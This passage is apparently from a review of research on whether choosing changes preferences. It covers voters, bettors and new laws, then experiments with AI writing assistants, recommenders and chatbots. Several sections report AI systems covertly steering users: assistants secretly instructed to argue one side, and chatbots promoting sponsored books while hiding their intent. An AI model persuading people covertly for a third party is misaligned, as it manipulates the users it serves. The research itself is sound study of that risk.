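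Laurin and colleagues' account implies that the desire would return. They suggest that people who rationalize a government that seems permanent may turn against it once they see similar governments fall. They did not tell people who faced a certain ban that the vote had been reopened, which would have tested this.

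## Field studies of voters and of people under new rules

Most of the experiments on restrictions took less than an hour, and people stood to lose little more than a toy, a poster or a good score on a practice test. In field studies, researchers follow people who have bet their own money, voted in a real presidential election or started living under a new law, and sometimes measure their attitudes years later. These researchers usually can't assign people at random, because they don't control who votes or which city bans something. They have to find a comparison group instead, and it may differ from the people they are studying.

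### Bettors at the racetrack

In 1968 the Canadian psychologists Robert Knox and James Inkster published a study of people placing $2 bets at a racetrack in Vancouver. They asked 69 people who were about to bet and 72 others who had just bet to rate their horse's chances from 1 to 7. The median rating was 3.48 before the bet and 4.81 after it. DePalma (2007), in *More On Cognitive Dissonance and Markets*, quotes the psychologist Robert Cialdini's remark that it was still the same horse on the same track, and considers the parallel with financial markets obvious.

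Each person answered only once, so the two groups were different people. Doubtful bettors may have left the queue without betting, and would then appear only in the first group. This can hardly explain the whole difference, because if we treat the medians as averages, about a third of the queue would have had to leave, and all of them would have had to give their horse the lowest possible rating.

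A last-minute change of mind is harder to rule out. Someone waiting to bet may name a horse she is still unsure about, then switch at the window to one she likes better. The people leaving the window have all made their final pick, so they should be somewhat more confident on average even if betting itself does not raise confidence.

Walker, Arrowood and Younger (1977), in *Postdecision Dissonance at the Fair*, repeated the study with visitors to the Canadian National Exhibition who were about to play a game of chance or had just committed to one. They found strong support for Knox and Inkster's reasoning. Thinking longer does not improve the odds in a game of chance, so a better final pick is a less likely explanation for greater confidence after committing, though hesitant visitors could still have walked away. Both studies measured confidence in winning, a belief that can grow without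 any change in preference.

### Old enough to vote

Voting seems to be a good test of dissonance theory because people choose freely, cannot take their vote back and may hear for years about what their candidate did wrong. *Correcting Mistakes* (Elinder, 2009) describes earlier tests. Beasley and Joslyn (2001) compared Americans' attitudes before and after presidential elections and found that people who reported voting had more polarized views of the candidates than people who reported abstaining. Anderson and colleagues (2004) found that after the British election of 1997, people who had voted for the governing party viewed the past economy more favorably than they had before.

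Both findings could arise without any effect of voting. People with strong opinions are more likely to turn out, so a vote reveals an attitude just as taking the toaster does. Campaigns also give voters information. Elinder imagines a group of voters who care about economic growth, learn late in the campaign that the government has managed it badly, and switch to the opposition, helping it win. A researcher who interviews people before the campaign ends and again after the election will find that the winner's voters have become more pessimistic about the economy, even though their views changed before they voted.

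The economists Washington and Mullainathan (2009), in *Sticking with Your Vote*, compared people by whether they had been old enough to vote, rather than by whether they had voted. Two years after a presidential election, an American aged 20 had been old enough to vote in it and one aged 19 had not. People don't choose their birthdays, so which group they fall in is not evidence of how much they liked the president. The comparison included the many eligible people who had not voted, which avoids the bias that arises in the essay experiment when researchers drop people who refuse to write.

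They measured how far apart the president's supporters and other people were in their ratings of him, and whether the gap was wider among those who had been old enough to vote:

extra gap = (supporters' average − others' average, among people old enough last time) − (the same difference among people too young)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that among people who could vote, supporters rate the president 70 out of 100 on average and others rate him 40, while among people who could not vote the averages are 63 and 42. The gap is 30 points in the first group and 21 in the second, a difference of 9 points. Washington and Mullainathan's actual estimate of this difference was 9.3 points, and they report that opinions were two to three times as polarized among the eligible. They found smaller effects when they compared opinions of senators elected in presidential years, when turnout is high,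 with opinions of senators elected in other years.

About 48 per cent of the eligible people in their data had voted. If the right to vote changes attitudes only by leading people to vote, the effect on those who voted must have been about twice the estimated effect of eligibility, or 19 points. Elinder found a gap of 21 points between the president's supporters and others among Americans about to vote for the first time. Nineteen points is a large effect for a single vote, so either the estimate is too high or eligibility also affects people in other ways.

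People who can vote may pay more attention to politics and hear more arguments for their own side, which could polarize them even if they felt no discomfort. *Voting Eligibility and Political Engagement* uses the same age cutoff to isolate the effect of eligibility on political engagement among thousands of Mexican high school seniors surveyed shortly before the 2018 general election. The cutoff removes the revealed-preference artifact, but it cannot by itself separate the effect of voting from the other effects of being eligible to vote.

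The definition of a supporter is another weak point, because people stated their party allegiance when they rated the president, and voting might have changed their allegiance too. Washington and Mullainathan therefore checked whether eligible people were more likely to hold extreme views of the president, regardless of party. Eligible people were, so the way the researchers sorted people into parties does not explain the result.

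### Elinder's challenge

If voting makes people loyal to their choice, sitting politicians have an unearned advantage. Washington and Mullainathan thought this might justify term limits, and worried that high turnout could lead to worse decisions. Elinder, a Swedish economist, pointed out that these conclusions follow only if the change in attitude lasts until people vote again. Washington and Mullainathan had looked for a lasting change just before the next presidential election and found none, but they thought their data were too imprecise to settle the question.

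Elinder used interviews from the weeks before eight Swedish elections between 1979 and 2002. He compared how much two groups liked the prime minister's party, on a scale from 0 to 10: people eligible to vote for the first time, and people of nearly the same age who had been eligible once before. Between 79 and 89 per cent of newly eligible Swedes voted, so abstainers diluted the comparison much less than in the American surveys, which he also reanalysed.

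The table gives his main estimates of the extra gap, with the Swedish figures converted to a scale from 0 to 100. The last row combines the two, giving more weight to the more precise estimate.

| Surveys just before an election | People | Extra gap | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1980–2000 | 632 | 1.8 | −5.4 to 9.1 |
| Sweden, 1979–2002 | 556 | −1.3 | −8.0 to 5.5 |
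| Both | 1,188 | 0.2 | −4.8 to 5.1 |

Neither country's estimate differs significantly from zero. Widening the age ranges and adjusting for age made little difference. Elinder also tried four other measures of attitude in Sweden and twelve in the United States, such as whether the president seemed moral or made people feel proud. Ten of the twelve American estimates had the opposite sign from the one dissonance theory predicts.

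Elinder concluded that dissonance has little relevance to elections. The combined interval excludes an effect as large as the 9.3 points found two years after an election, but an effect of 3 or 4 points falls well within it. The American figure is also fragile. Washington and Mullainathan had reported 0.144 for the same analysis, and Elinder attributes the difference to two additional people in his sample.

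The two sets of results need not conflict, since researchers measured attitudes at different points between elections. Elinder suggests that attitudes may drift back over time, or that people admit their mistake once they can correct it. A third possibility is that first-time voters' views have also polarized by the weeks before an election, when they have heard the campaign and often decided whom to support. The gap would then close because the comparison group had caught up, even if the earlier voters' attitudes had not changed.

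The most important outcome for term limits is whether people vote the same way again. Washington and Mullainathan estimated that eligibility in an earlier election raised the chance of a repeat vote by about two percentage points, and Elinder's estimate for Sweden was seven points. Both estimates are too imprecise to be useful, and the Swedish confidence interval includes a seven-point decrease.

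In *Tactical voting and party preferences*, Bølstad, Dinas and Riera studied people who vote for a party other than their favourite, usually because their favourite cannot win. They found that these voters grew fonder of the party they voted for, which dissonance could explain but habit should not. Unlike eligibility, however, a tactical vote is a choice, and among people who give a second party the same rating, those willing to vote for it probably already like it a little more.

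### Supporting a candidate in an experiment

Artiga González, Capozza and Granic (2022), in *Can Cognitive Dissonance Theory Explain Action Induced Changes in Political Preferences?*, object that voters also talk to other people. In American surveys from 1980 to 2020, they found that people who had done more for a campaign, such as attending rallies or persuading others, warmed more to their candidate after the election. More effort should cause more dissonance, but people at rallies also hear others praise the candidate, which could also warm them to the candidate.

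To remove the company of other people, they ran an online experiment with 1,203 Americans in July 2021. Participants gave their views on corporate taxes and legal immigration on scales from 0 to 100. Each was then assigned the nearer of two invented candidates, whose positions were at 10 or 90 on each scale and so were usually more extreme than the participant's own. Participants pressed a button as often as they could for a minute, competing for $0.21 against the score of someone from an earlier session. Two thirds were told that their clicks supported their candidate, who would win the election if they won and lose it if they lost. The others competed only for the money.

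The researchers randomly used either a very high or a very low rival score, so luck decided almost everyone's result. They analysed the 1,106 people whose click counts fell between the two scores. Among people who lost, those who had worked for a candidate moved closer to his policies, while those who had competed only for money moved slightly further away. People whose candidate won did not change their views.

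Artiga González and colleagues infer that wasted effort causes dissonance and that earlier studies may have overestimated its effect. However, part of the difference came from the comparison group, perhaps because losing money put people in a bad mood. Supporters of losing candidates moved towards those candidates' policies but rated the candidates slightly lower than before. Nobody had chosen a candidate, so the many dissonance researchers who consider perceived choice essential would not have expected much change.

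The result also fits poorly with the finding about presidents. Elinder describes the 9.3 points as the difference between eligible and ineligible people who sided with the president's party, and few of these people would have backed the losing candidate. If only defeat causes dissonance, something else must explain their enthusiasm.

### New rules and a new president

Researchers can study a change in the law as an abrupt event that the people affected usually did not choose. Laurin and her colleagues had found in the laboratory that people rationalize restrictions they regard as certain. She then asked whether people rationalize an expected change even more once it takes effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* (2018) describes her three field studies.

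In the first study, she used Facebook advertisements to recruit people in San Francisco, which was about to restrict the sale of water in plastic bottles. People who answered on the Tuesday after the ban began were more favourable to it than people who answered on the Tuesday before. The ordinance covered sales on city property, so most residents could still buy a bottle at a corner shop and had little loss to rationalize.

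Different people answered the survey on the two Tuesdays, as at the racetrack. Opponents of a ban may be more willing to respond while it still seems possible to stop it than they are a week later. News coverage is another possible explanation, since reporters tend to explain the purpose of a law when it takes effect.

In the second study, Laurin surveyed Ontario smokers twice about how much of their smoking they did in parks and on restaurant patios, where the province was about to ban it. Those who answered again after the ban began gave lower figures than they had the first time, while those who answered again just before it began did not change theirs. Laurin suggests that people played down how much the law would affect them, much as her drivers had played down the importance of their phones.

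Because the same people answered both times, differences in who responds to surveys are less of a concern here. But smokers may have obeyed the law and then misremembered their old habits in light of their new ones, or they may have been reluctant to admit to something that was now illegal. The ban also began on New Year's Day 2015, and many smokers try to cut down at that time of year.

In her third study, which she registered in advance, Laurin surveyed Americans twice before Donald Trump's first inauguration in January 2017 and once in the three days after it. Attitudes to his presidency improved after he took office, even among people who had wanted another candidate and people who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony. His presidency also felt more real to respondents, and this seemed to account for the improvement.

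The reaction of those who disliked the ceremony is evidence against the idea that it simply won people over. The two earlier surveys also help, because a steady trend already under way should show up between them. They cannot rule out the effect of other news from the same weekend, or the goodwill that some people feel they owe any new president. The evidence that attitudes changed because the presidency felt real is weaker, since Laurin measured that feeling along with the attitudes and did not vary it. People may have warmed to the new president first and then found his presidency easier to accept as real.

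*Inaugurating Rationalization*, Laurin's own report, claims to rule out alternative explanations. Each of the three results has a plausible rival explanation, but no single rival explains all of them. Coverage of a bottle ban might explain one result and New Year's resolutions another, whereas all three events involved an expected change becoming reality. This is a good reason to believe in the direction of the effect but a weaker reason to trust its size, because several small biases could each have added to it.

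### Agreement with the laboratory

If individual ratings of a president have a standard deviation of 25 points, Washington and Mullainathan's 9.3 points can be roughly compared with laboratory results. It is a d of about 0.37 for everyone eligible to vote, and nearly 0.8 for those who actually voted if the vote alone was responsible. The free-choice experiments that correct for the artifact give a d of 0.26 or 0.40, usually within an hour of the choice. It would be surprising if the effect were twice as large after two years.

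The combined estimate in the table for the period just before the next election has an upper limit of 5.1 points. About two thirds of the people it covers had probably voted, so the upper limit among voters is about 8 points, or a d of 0.3. The surveys are therefore compatible with no lasting effect or with one as large as the smaller laboratory estimate. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require several times as many young voters.

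Laurin's laboratory theory did not predict one of the field results on constraint. Trump's inauguration was all but certain a week beforehand, yet attitudes still shifted when it took place. Certainty may therefore be only part of what makes people adjust. Kay's students and voters had already begun to adjust to events that were merely likely, so a change taking effect probably speeds up an adjustment that has already begun.

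Three days is also too short to tell whether people go on adjusting for months. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, which applies Laurin's findings to New York's charge on drivers, describes mixed evidence from two Supreme Court rulings. American support for abortion rights rose in the year after Roe v. Wade, but attitudes shifted less after the court legalized same-sex marriage. There was no comparison group for either ruling, and opinion on both subjects could have been changing anyway.

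## Experiments in which AI systems shape what people choose or write

Elinder and Laurin had to wait for an election or a new law and then find suitable people to compare, but researchers who study software can decide at random what each person sees. An AI writing assistant can offer some people sentences in favour of a policy and others sentences against it. A recommender system, which predicts what customers will like, can promote different products to different people. Because the assignment is random, existing tastes cannot explain why the groups end up different.

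It is much harder to tell why people changed their minds. They may have read a good argument, followed a number on the screen, or got used to an idea, and none of these requires discomfort. No experiment on AI systems seems to have isolated an effect of dissonance so far.

### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

Earlier work had suggested that biased writing assistants affect film and restaurant reviews. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested whether such assistants also affect opinions on a public question. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences, in a mock-up of a Reddit discussion, on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-3 whenever they paused, and could accept them word by word with the tab key. Using hidden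 instructions, the researchers had the model argue to one group that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad.

Writers were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the side their assistant favoured. In a survey afterwards, 35 per cent of the control group said social media was good for society, compared with 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant. The shift in opinion was d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and d = 0.19 for the critical one.

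Few people noticed the assistant's bias. Only 10 per cent of those whose views matched its suggestions, and 30 per cent of those whose views conflicted with them, thought the suggestions were unbalanced.

The closest dissonance design is the forced-compliance essay, but nobody told these writers which side to take. They set out to give their own view, and the assistant suggested text favoring one position, a few words at a time. The shift is similar in size to the difference in the 2024 replication between students who had argued for higher fees and those who had written a neutral essay (d = 0.26). About a quarter of the assisted writers accepted no suggestions, and Jakesch and colleagues kept them in the comparison, which avoids the bias from dropping people who refuse.

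Selection does affect one of their arguments. They take the assistant's strong influence on people who often accepted its suggestions as a sign that writing changed opinions. But people accepted more suggestions when they already agreed with the assistant, so accepting a suggestion is evidence of an existing attitude, just as choosing the toaster is.

Jakesch and colleagues also did not measure opinions beforehand or include a group that read the arguments without writing. Two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, involving 2,582 people, did both. Dolan (2026) describes them in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

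In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote unaided, and some received suggestions from the model GPT-3.5, each about 24 words long and in favour of testing. Others read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing unaided. People who had the suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the model's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote without suggestions or the list. The suggestions also had more effect than the list.

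In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people, then weeks later had each of them write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 offered conservative suggestions on some topics and liberal ones on others. Opinions moved towards the side GPT-4 had suggested, while the control group's did not move. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, calls this "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

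### What the writing adds

The fixed list is the best control for plain persuasion in any of these experiments, because it gave people the model's arguments without the assistant. The match is imperfect because people can skim a list and forget it, whereas the assistant's suggestions keep appearing while they are looking for something to say. The assistant's stronger effect may therefore come from repeated, better-timed exposure rather than from having written the words.

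About 30 per cent of the people who had the assistant accepted none of its words, yet their opinions shifted too. If they were mostly people who disagreed with it, as in the 2023 experiment, selection should have hidden this shift. They had no borrowed statement to justify, but the suggestions could still have changed what they wrote in their own words.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, looked at how an AI assistant might influence what people write. They replayed writing sessions to 19 people and asked what they had been thinking, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions with an opinionated assistant. Writers often judged a suggestion before they had finished working out their own ideas, then continued in its direction. Topics that the assistant had suggested tended to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers allowed for text that people had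 accepted directly. Writers' own choice of topic could explain some of this link, because the assistant bases its suggestions on the text so far, so someone who has started writing about bullying will see more suggestions about bullying.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. She listed dissonance, self-perception and "biased scanning", in which arguments for one side come to mind more easily because people have just been using them, as possible mechanisms. The writers' feelings about their texts do not identify the mechanism either. Bhat and colleagues' participants felt fully in control because they could always edit the text, which dissonance researchers would call high perceived choice. But *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) reports that people felt less ownership of texts they had written with AI help.

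If dissonance causes the change in opinion, people who feel little ownership of what they wrote should change their minds less, because they could use the computer's suggestion as an excuse, like the $20 in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment. Biased scanning gives no reason to expect this. In the ownership study, personalizing the suggestions to the writer's style restored some of the lost ownership without changing the workload. An experimenter could therefore offer the same arguments to one group in their own style and to another in a generic style. A larger shift in the first group would favour dissonance, as long as both groups used about the same number of suggestions.

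### Warnings

In Williams-Ceci's second experiment, the researchers told some people before they wrote, and others afterwards, that the assistant was biased. Neither message reduced the shift in opinion.

Warnings have worked better in other settings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that when ChatGPT openly tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics, it changed fewer minds if people believed it was politically biased. In the experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified patterns of dark and light cells, and an AI system gave wrong advice on one type of pattern. In a later phase, people who had received the bad advice misclassified 24 per cent of those patterns if they had not been warned and 15 per cent if they had. People who had never received the advice misclassified 6 per cent.

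The difference may arise because people can discount an argument they hear from a biased source, but a writer who looks back at an essay sees reasons in what appear to be her own words. Self-perception would have much the same effect, as would finding a few of the arguments convincing. The experiments also differ in topic, task and the wording of the warnings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

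### Altered ratings and random recommendations

Recommender systems can influence people's ratings just by displaying a predicted rating. In a 2011 workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues describe an earlier study by Cosley and colleagues in which people rated films they had rated before. People were highly consistent when the screen showed no prediction. When it showed a "predicted" rating one point above or below their old one, their new ratings moved in that direction.

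In the first experiment by Adomavicius and colleagues, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom for the first time. The researchers told most of them, before or after watching, that a recommender system predicted they would rate it either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5. The researchers had assigned these numbers at random.

Viewers' own ratings moved towards the rating the system showed them. Psychologists call this pull of a starting value on a later judgement anchoring, and have produced it even with numbers from a wheel of fortune. According to *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, the 2013 journal version, the pull depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they were not just copying a number but also seem to have treated it as information about the programme. The group later studied what people are willing to pay in *Effects of Online Recommendations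 on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay*.

Nobody in the sitcom experiment chose the programme, so there was no decision to justify. The most similar dissonance experiments are Kay's on election forecasts, in which an expert's prediction changed how people rated a candidate. It is also unclear whether the displayed rating changed how much viewers enjoyed the episode. Someone undecided between a 3 and a 3.5 may pick whichever is closer to the displayed number. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), which compares people's forecasts of their own film ratings with a recommender's, still lists this effect among the problems with using ratings to measure taste.

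In *Investigating Mere-Presence Effects of Recommendations on the Consumer Choice Process*, Köcher, Jannach and colleagues (2016) asked 164 people to choose from 18 backpacks in an invented online shop and 239 people to choose from 24 hotels in another. For half of the people, they marked one random item as recommended. People picked the recommended item 6.7 per cent of the time for backpacks and 3.8 per cent for hotels, about as often as chance would predict.

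But they tended to pick something similar. The backpacks they chose weighed 2.26 kg on average when the recommended one was light and 2.60 kg when it was heavy. Hotel choices followed the recommended hotel's price, guest rating and distance from the centre, but not its number of stars. Seeing a recommendation also went with more confidence in the choice for backpacks, though the difference was only just statistically significant, but not for hotels. The study shows that a recommendation can steer a choice. It doesn't show whether the choice then changed how much people liked the items, because nothing was really for sale and nobody rated the items before and after choosing.

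AI systems may steer people's choices partly by giving them information. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022) describes a test of this that randomizes which films are recommended to users of the film site MovieLens and asks them, before they watch the films, how good they expect them to be.

### Shopping with a chatbot

Chatbots can both recommend a product and argue for it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 regular readers choose an e-book to receive after the study. A randomly chosen fifth of the books were "sponsored". People either used an ordinary search page or talked to one of five AI models, which in some conditions had instructions to push the sponsored books.

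| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books | Change in share keeping the book, after the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| High in the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| First in the chatbot's list | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
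| Chatbot argued for them while hiding its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

When the chatbot argued for the sponsored books, the share of people choosing one was 5.7 percentage points lower with warnings and labels. This difference was not statistically significant, though the data are compatible with a reduction of as much as 12 points.

The last column comes from a test similar to the later-choice measure in free-choice research. After choosing, people could keep the book or take $1 instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, and the conditions did not differ significantly. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the choice again. In the conditions where the chatbot had argued for the books, the share keeping them fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly a seventh.

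Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots produced real conviction, because people who had been talked into a book kept it about as often as people who had found one by searching. But most people in every condition preferred a dollar, so the conviction was not deep. The test also doesn't show where the conviction came from. The chatbot's praise could have raised a reader's opinion of the book before she chose it, and choosing it could have raised her opinion further. To separate the two effects, a chatbot would have to praise the same book to two groups, then let one group choose and give the book to the other. Even then, the readers who chose the book would be the ones the praise had impressed most, unless the analysis also counted those who turned it down.

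Other researchers have varied how much control shoppers seem to have. Syracuse University's *Sense of Autonomy Enhances Consumer Decision Making with AI* (2025) describes field and laboratory experiments in which shoppers bought more, and were more satisfied with their decisions, when a shop presented its AI recommender as helping them rather than taking over. This difference in presentation is the nearest equivalent to the perceived-choice instruction in the essay experiments. But dissonance is not the only possible explanation, because shoppers might also be pleased with a shop that seems to respect them, or buy things that suit them better when they feel free to ignore the advice.

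There is little evidence on how much people like the result when an assistant makes the whole decision for them. Mari, Mandelli and Algesheimer (2025), in *AI-Assisted Shopping on Voice Assistants*, built a shopping app for Amazon's Alexa to study when people delegate, and varied the brand and price of the first product it recommended to 484 participants. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compares films, books and podcasts that people chose with ones that AI agents chose for them. The agents' choices were less distinctive and less varied, and people with unusual tastes were generally no more likely than others to get unusual selections. The researchers did not measure whether people came to like the selections.

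### Getting a partner one did not choose

The closest comparison between liking a chosen option and liking an assigned one concerns emotional support. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI chatbot or a human stranger, and about two thirds chose the AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one or the other, regardless of their answer, for a five-minute text conversation. The chatbot was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the analysis covered 944 people who had shared an experience.

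Among people who talked to an AI, those who had asked for one rated the conversation better than those who had asked for a human, with a d between about 0.25 and 0.4 depending on the question. People who had asked for a human and got one were no happier with the conversation than people who had asked for an AI and got a human.

The artifact that Chen and Risen described can explain this result, so it is not clear evidence that choosing something makes people like it more. The researchers assigned the partners at random, but participants made their own choices. People who asked for the AI already thought it less judgmental and better at giving advice, so they would probably have rated it higher even without being asked to choose. Ratings by a separate AI model showed no difference in how empathetic the chatbot had been towards people who had and had not asked for it. If choosing had been enough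 to raise liking, it should also have raised liking for the human partners.

Their finding about later choices does not have this problem. When asked whom they would prefer to talk to in future, 70.1 per cent of people who had just talked to the AI picked an AI, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human. The shift appeared both in people who had wanted the AI and in people who had wanted a human, so it did not depend on whether people got the partner they had chosen.

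Assigned options had no such effect in the holiday experiments, where people only imagined the places. Shi's participants had tried the chatbot, and many were surprised by how supportive it was. Elster would call this learning if the new preference lasts.

In a study by Shi and colleagues with OpenAI, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Their preferences for discussing personal matters shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. If familiarity with the chatbot alone had caused the shift, it would have occurred whatever people talked about.

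### Looking for the discomfort

Few of these researchers measured discomfort, though *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) comes closest to doing so. In that experiment, people made moral decisions after seeing advice from other people, from an AI, or from an AI that gave its reasons, while a control group saw no advice. The researchers expected the advice to cause inner conflict, but negative feelings rose over the session by about the same amount in all four groups. The task itself seems to have been unpleasant. The questionnaires came only before and after the session, so they could have missed brief discomfort when people disagreed with the advice.

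Experimenters could borrow better tests from the older literature. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) has already applied choice blindness to AI, by showing 50 people a response they had rejected as if they had picked it. For writing, the most useful model is Zanna and Cooper's pill experiment. Researchers could tell some users of a biased writing assistant that its flickering suggestions often make people tense, and tell the others nothing. If discomfort about the text changes users' opinions, those who can blame the flickering should change less, whereas new arguments and repeated exposure should affect both groups equally. If the effects were as small as those Jakesch and colleagues found, the experiment would need about 400 people in each group, roughly thirty times as many as Zanna and Cooper had.

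## What the findings imply for choices arranged by AI systems

Companies that run recommender systems and chatbots log what people saw, what they clicked and how they rated it later. If choosing changes preferences, the system has partly shaped the people in these logs. If choices mostly reveal preferences, the system can appear to have changed people whose preferences stayed the same.

### Drift in the logs

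An analyst who sorts users by what they clicked repeats the mistake of the free-choice experiment. Suppose a video service estimates from early data that some users like cooking and travel videos equally. In fact, a third of them prefer cooking by one point, a third prefer travel by one point, and a third have no preference. The service offers each of these users one video of each kind. Users with a preference follow it 80 per cent of the time, and the others pick at random.

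Of every three users, one of each type, an average of 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.5 will click on cooking. These people like cooking more than travel by an average of (0.8 − 0.2)/1.5 = 0.4 points, and their later ratings will reflect this. People who clicked on travel will rate travel higher by the same amount. An analyst who thinks everyone started out liking both equally will conclude that the service is splitting its audience into two camps, although nobody's tastes have changed.

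Engineers already correct for a related problem, which is that many ratings are missing from the logs. *It Is Different When Items Are Older* (2021) explains that logged ratings mostly cover items that users chose to rate or that the system selected to show them, and it models the probability that each rating gets recorded. This helps with missing ratings, but it cannot show whether someone's taste changed between two logged ratings.

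The service could find out by promoting cooking to a random half of its users and travel to the rest, then comparing everyone in the two halves, regardless of what they clicked. If tastes are steady, the two halves will like cooking equally on average. Suppose instead that each click shifts a user's preference 0.2 points towards the kind clicked, and that promoting cooking raises the share of users who click on it from 40 to 60 per cent. Cooking's average lead over travel will then be 0.08 points larger in the half shown more cooking. If individual leads have a standard deviation of 1 point, the service would need about 2,500 users in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. A large platform could easily run a study of that size, though few laboratories could.

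Random promotion measures the recommendation's whole effect, including what people learn by watching. To isolate the effect of choosing, the service could copy Chen and Risen's rate-rate-choose control and have a random half of its users choose only after the second rating. When the ratings were sorted by click, the users who chose late would still show the 0.4-point lead that comes from steady tastes, and any extra lead among those who chose earlier would be real change. The service would have to hold back the videos until everyone had given the second rating.

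Randomized experiments can still mislead when the recommender is also learning. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that tried to get users to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform showed a random group of users more videos in which celebrities urged them to rest. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75 per cent and overall use by 2.18 per cent, and some of the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign.

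Luo and colleagues think that many of those users already liked celebrity videos and did not acquire the taste during the campaign. The recommender had shown them too few of these videos to detect the preference. The campaign supplied the missing data, and their feeds then contained more celebrity videos. A platform could test this explanation by preventing the recommender from learning from the campaign for a random subset of users. If use also stayed high in that group, their tastes had probably changed.

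Another method uses bots in place of users. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023) describes bots that all start by watching the same videos as a real person. One bot then keeps watching what that person watched, while others follow simple rules such as taking the top suggestion. Bots have no tastes, so any difference in what they watch comes from the recommender or the rule. The method measures what the system would recommend, but not how the recommendations affect the person watching.

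Some changes in people's preferences are real and unrelated to the AI system. For *HorizonBench* (2026), researchers asked 160 people to rate preferences related to a planned life event before it happened and again two weeks later. After 17.5 per cent of the events, between two and five of six related preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that may be noise, but careless rating does not easily explain such large shifts in several preferences at once. Ordinary conversations do not show when or why such changes happen, so the researchers tested AI assistants on generated conversations in which they knew the cause of every change.

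### Small steps that add up

An effect that is small after one choice could matter if it builds up. Suppose that a person likes two options equally, and that each choice moves her liking 0.2 towards the option she picked. A common formula for noisy choices gives her chance of picking the current favourite:

chance of picking the leader = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

With no gap the chance is 50 per cent. After one choice the gap is 0.2 and the chance is 55 per cent, and after five identical choices the gap is 1 and the chance is 73 per cent. The last figure assumes that each choice adds the same amount to the gap. Later choices could add less, as in the model by Hornsby and Love, where people learn less from choices that were easy to predict. The gap might also fade between choices.

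| Identical choices so far | Every step is 0.2 | Steps shrink as choices become predictable | A fifth of the old gap fades before each new step | Step is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% | 50% |
| 5 | 73% | 69% | 66% | 50% |
| 10 | 88% | 79% | 71% | 50% |

If each choice strengthened a person's preference for the chosen option by a constant step, most people would still not make ten identical choices in a row, but lopsided records would be much more common. After ten choices, 36 per cent of people would have picked the same option at least eight times, compared with 11 per cent if choosing had no effect. A log of these choices could not be used to tell whether choosing had changed people's preferences, because a population whose members had different, steady tastes from the start would also include many people who nearly always picked the same option.

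The lottery experiment suggests that the step is close to zero for sums of money with stated odds. In the simplest analysis by Alós-Ferrer and Granic, people picked a lottery 0.4 percentage points more often if they had earlier chosen it than if they had rejected it, with a standard error of 1.7 points. On the model's scale this is a difference of about 0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.16 to 0.20. A step of 0.2, split evenly between the chosen and rejected options, would produce a difference of 0.2, at the edge of the interval. But the earlier choices were obvious, so the experiment is weaker evidence about close calls, even between sums of money.

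Electricity tariffs and identical flights at different fares are probably similar to the lotteries, because people can compare them on price. Holidays, snacks and art prints are least like the lotteries, and the experiments that correct for the artifact found most of their effects with options like these. Alós-Ferrer and Granic give the example of a shopper who buys a shampoo on special offer, later forgets about the offer, and concludes that she must like the shampoo because she bought it. Someone who forgets that an assistant recommended a song could make the same mistake. Preferences can change more when people have to try the options, such as a chatbot they might confide in, but much of that change is learning and would happen even without a choice.

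A system that decides what people see can exploit this process without anyone intending it to. In the model of *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022), people's tastes shift towards recommended content they are inclined to like and away from content they are inclined to dislike. A recommender can therefore do well by finding anything a user is inclined to like and repeating it. The paper also gives a method for mixing content that keeps tastes roughly unchanged, but it requires knowing the person's initial tastes, which the system can learn only by making recommendations that change them.

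### What later approval is worth

Designers often judge a system by asking people afterwards whether they are happy with what they chose. If choosing something makes people like it more, they will be somewhat happier whatever options the system offered. The corrected estimates of the effect, 0.26 from Izuma and Murayama and 0.40 from Enisman and colleagues, give a rough idea of its size.

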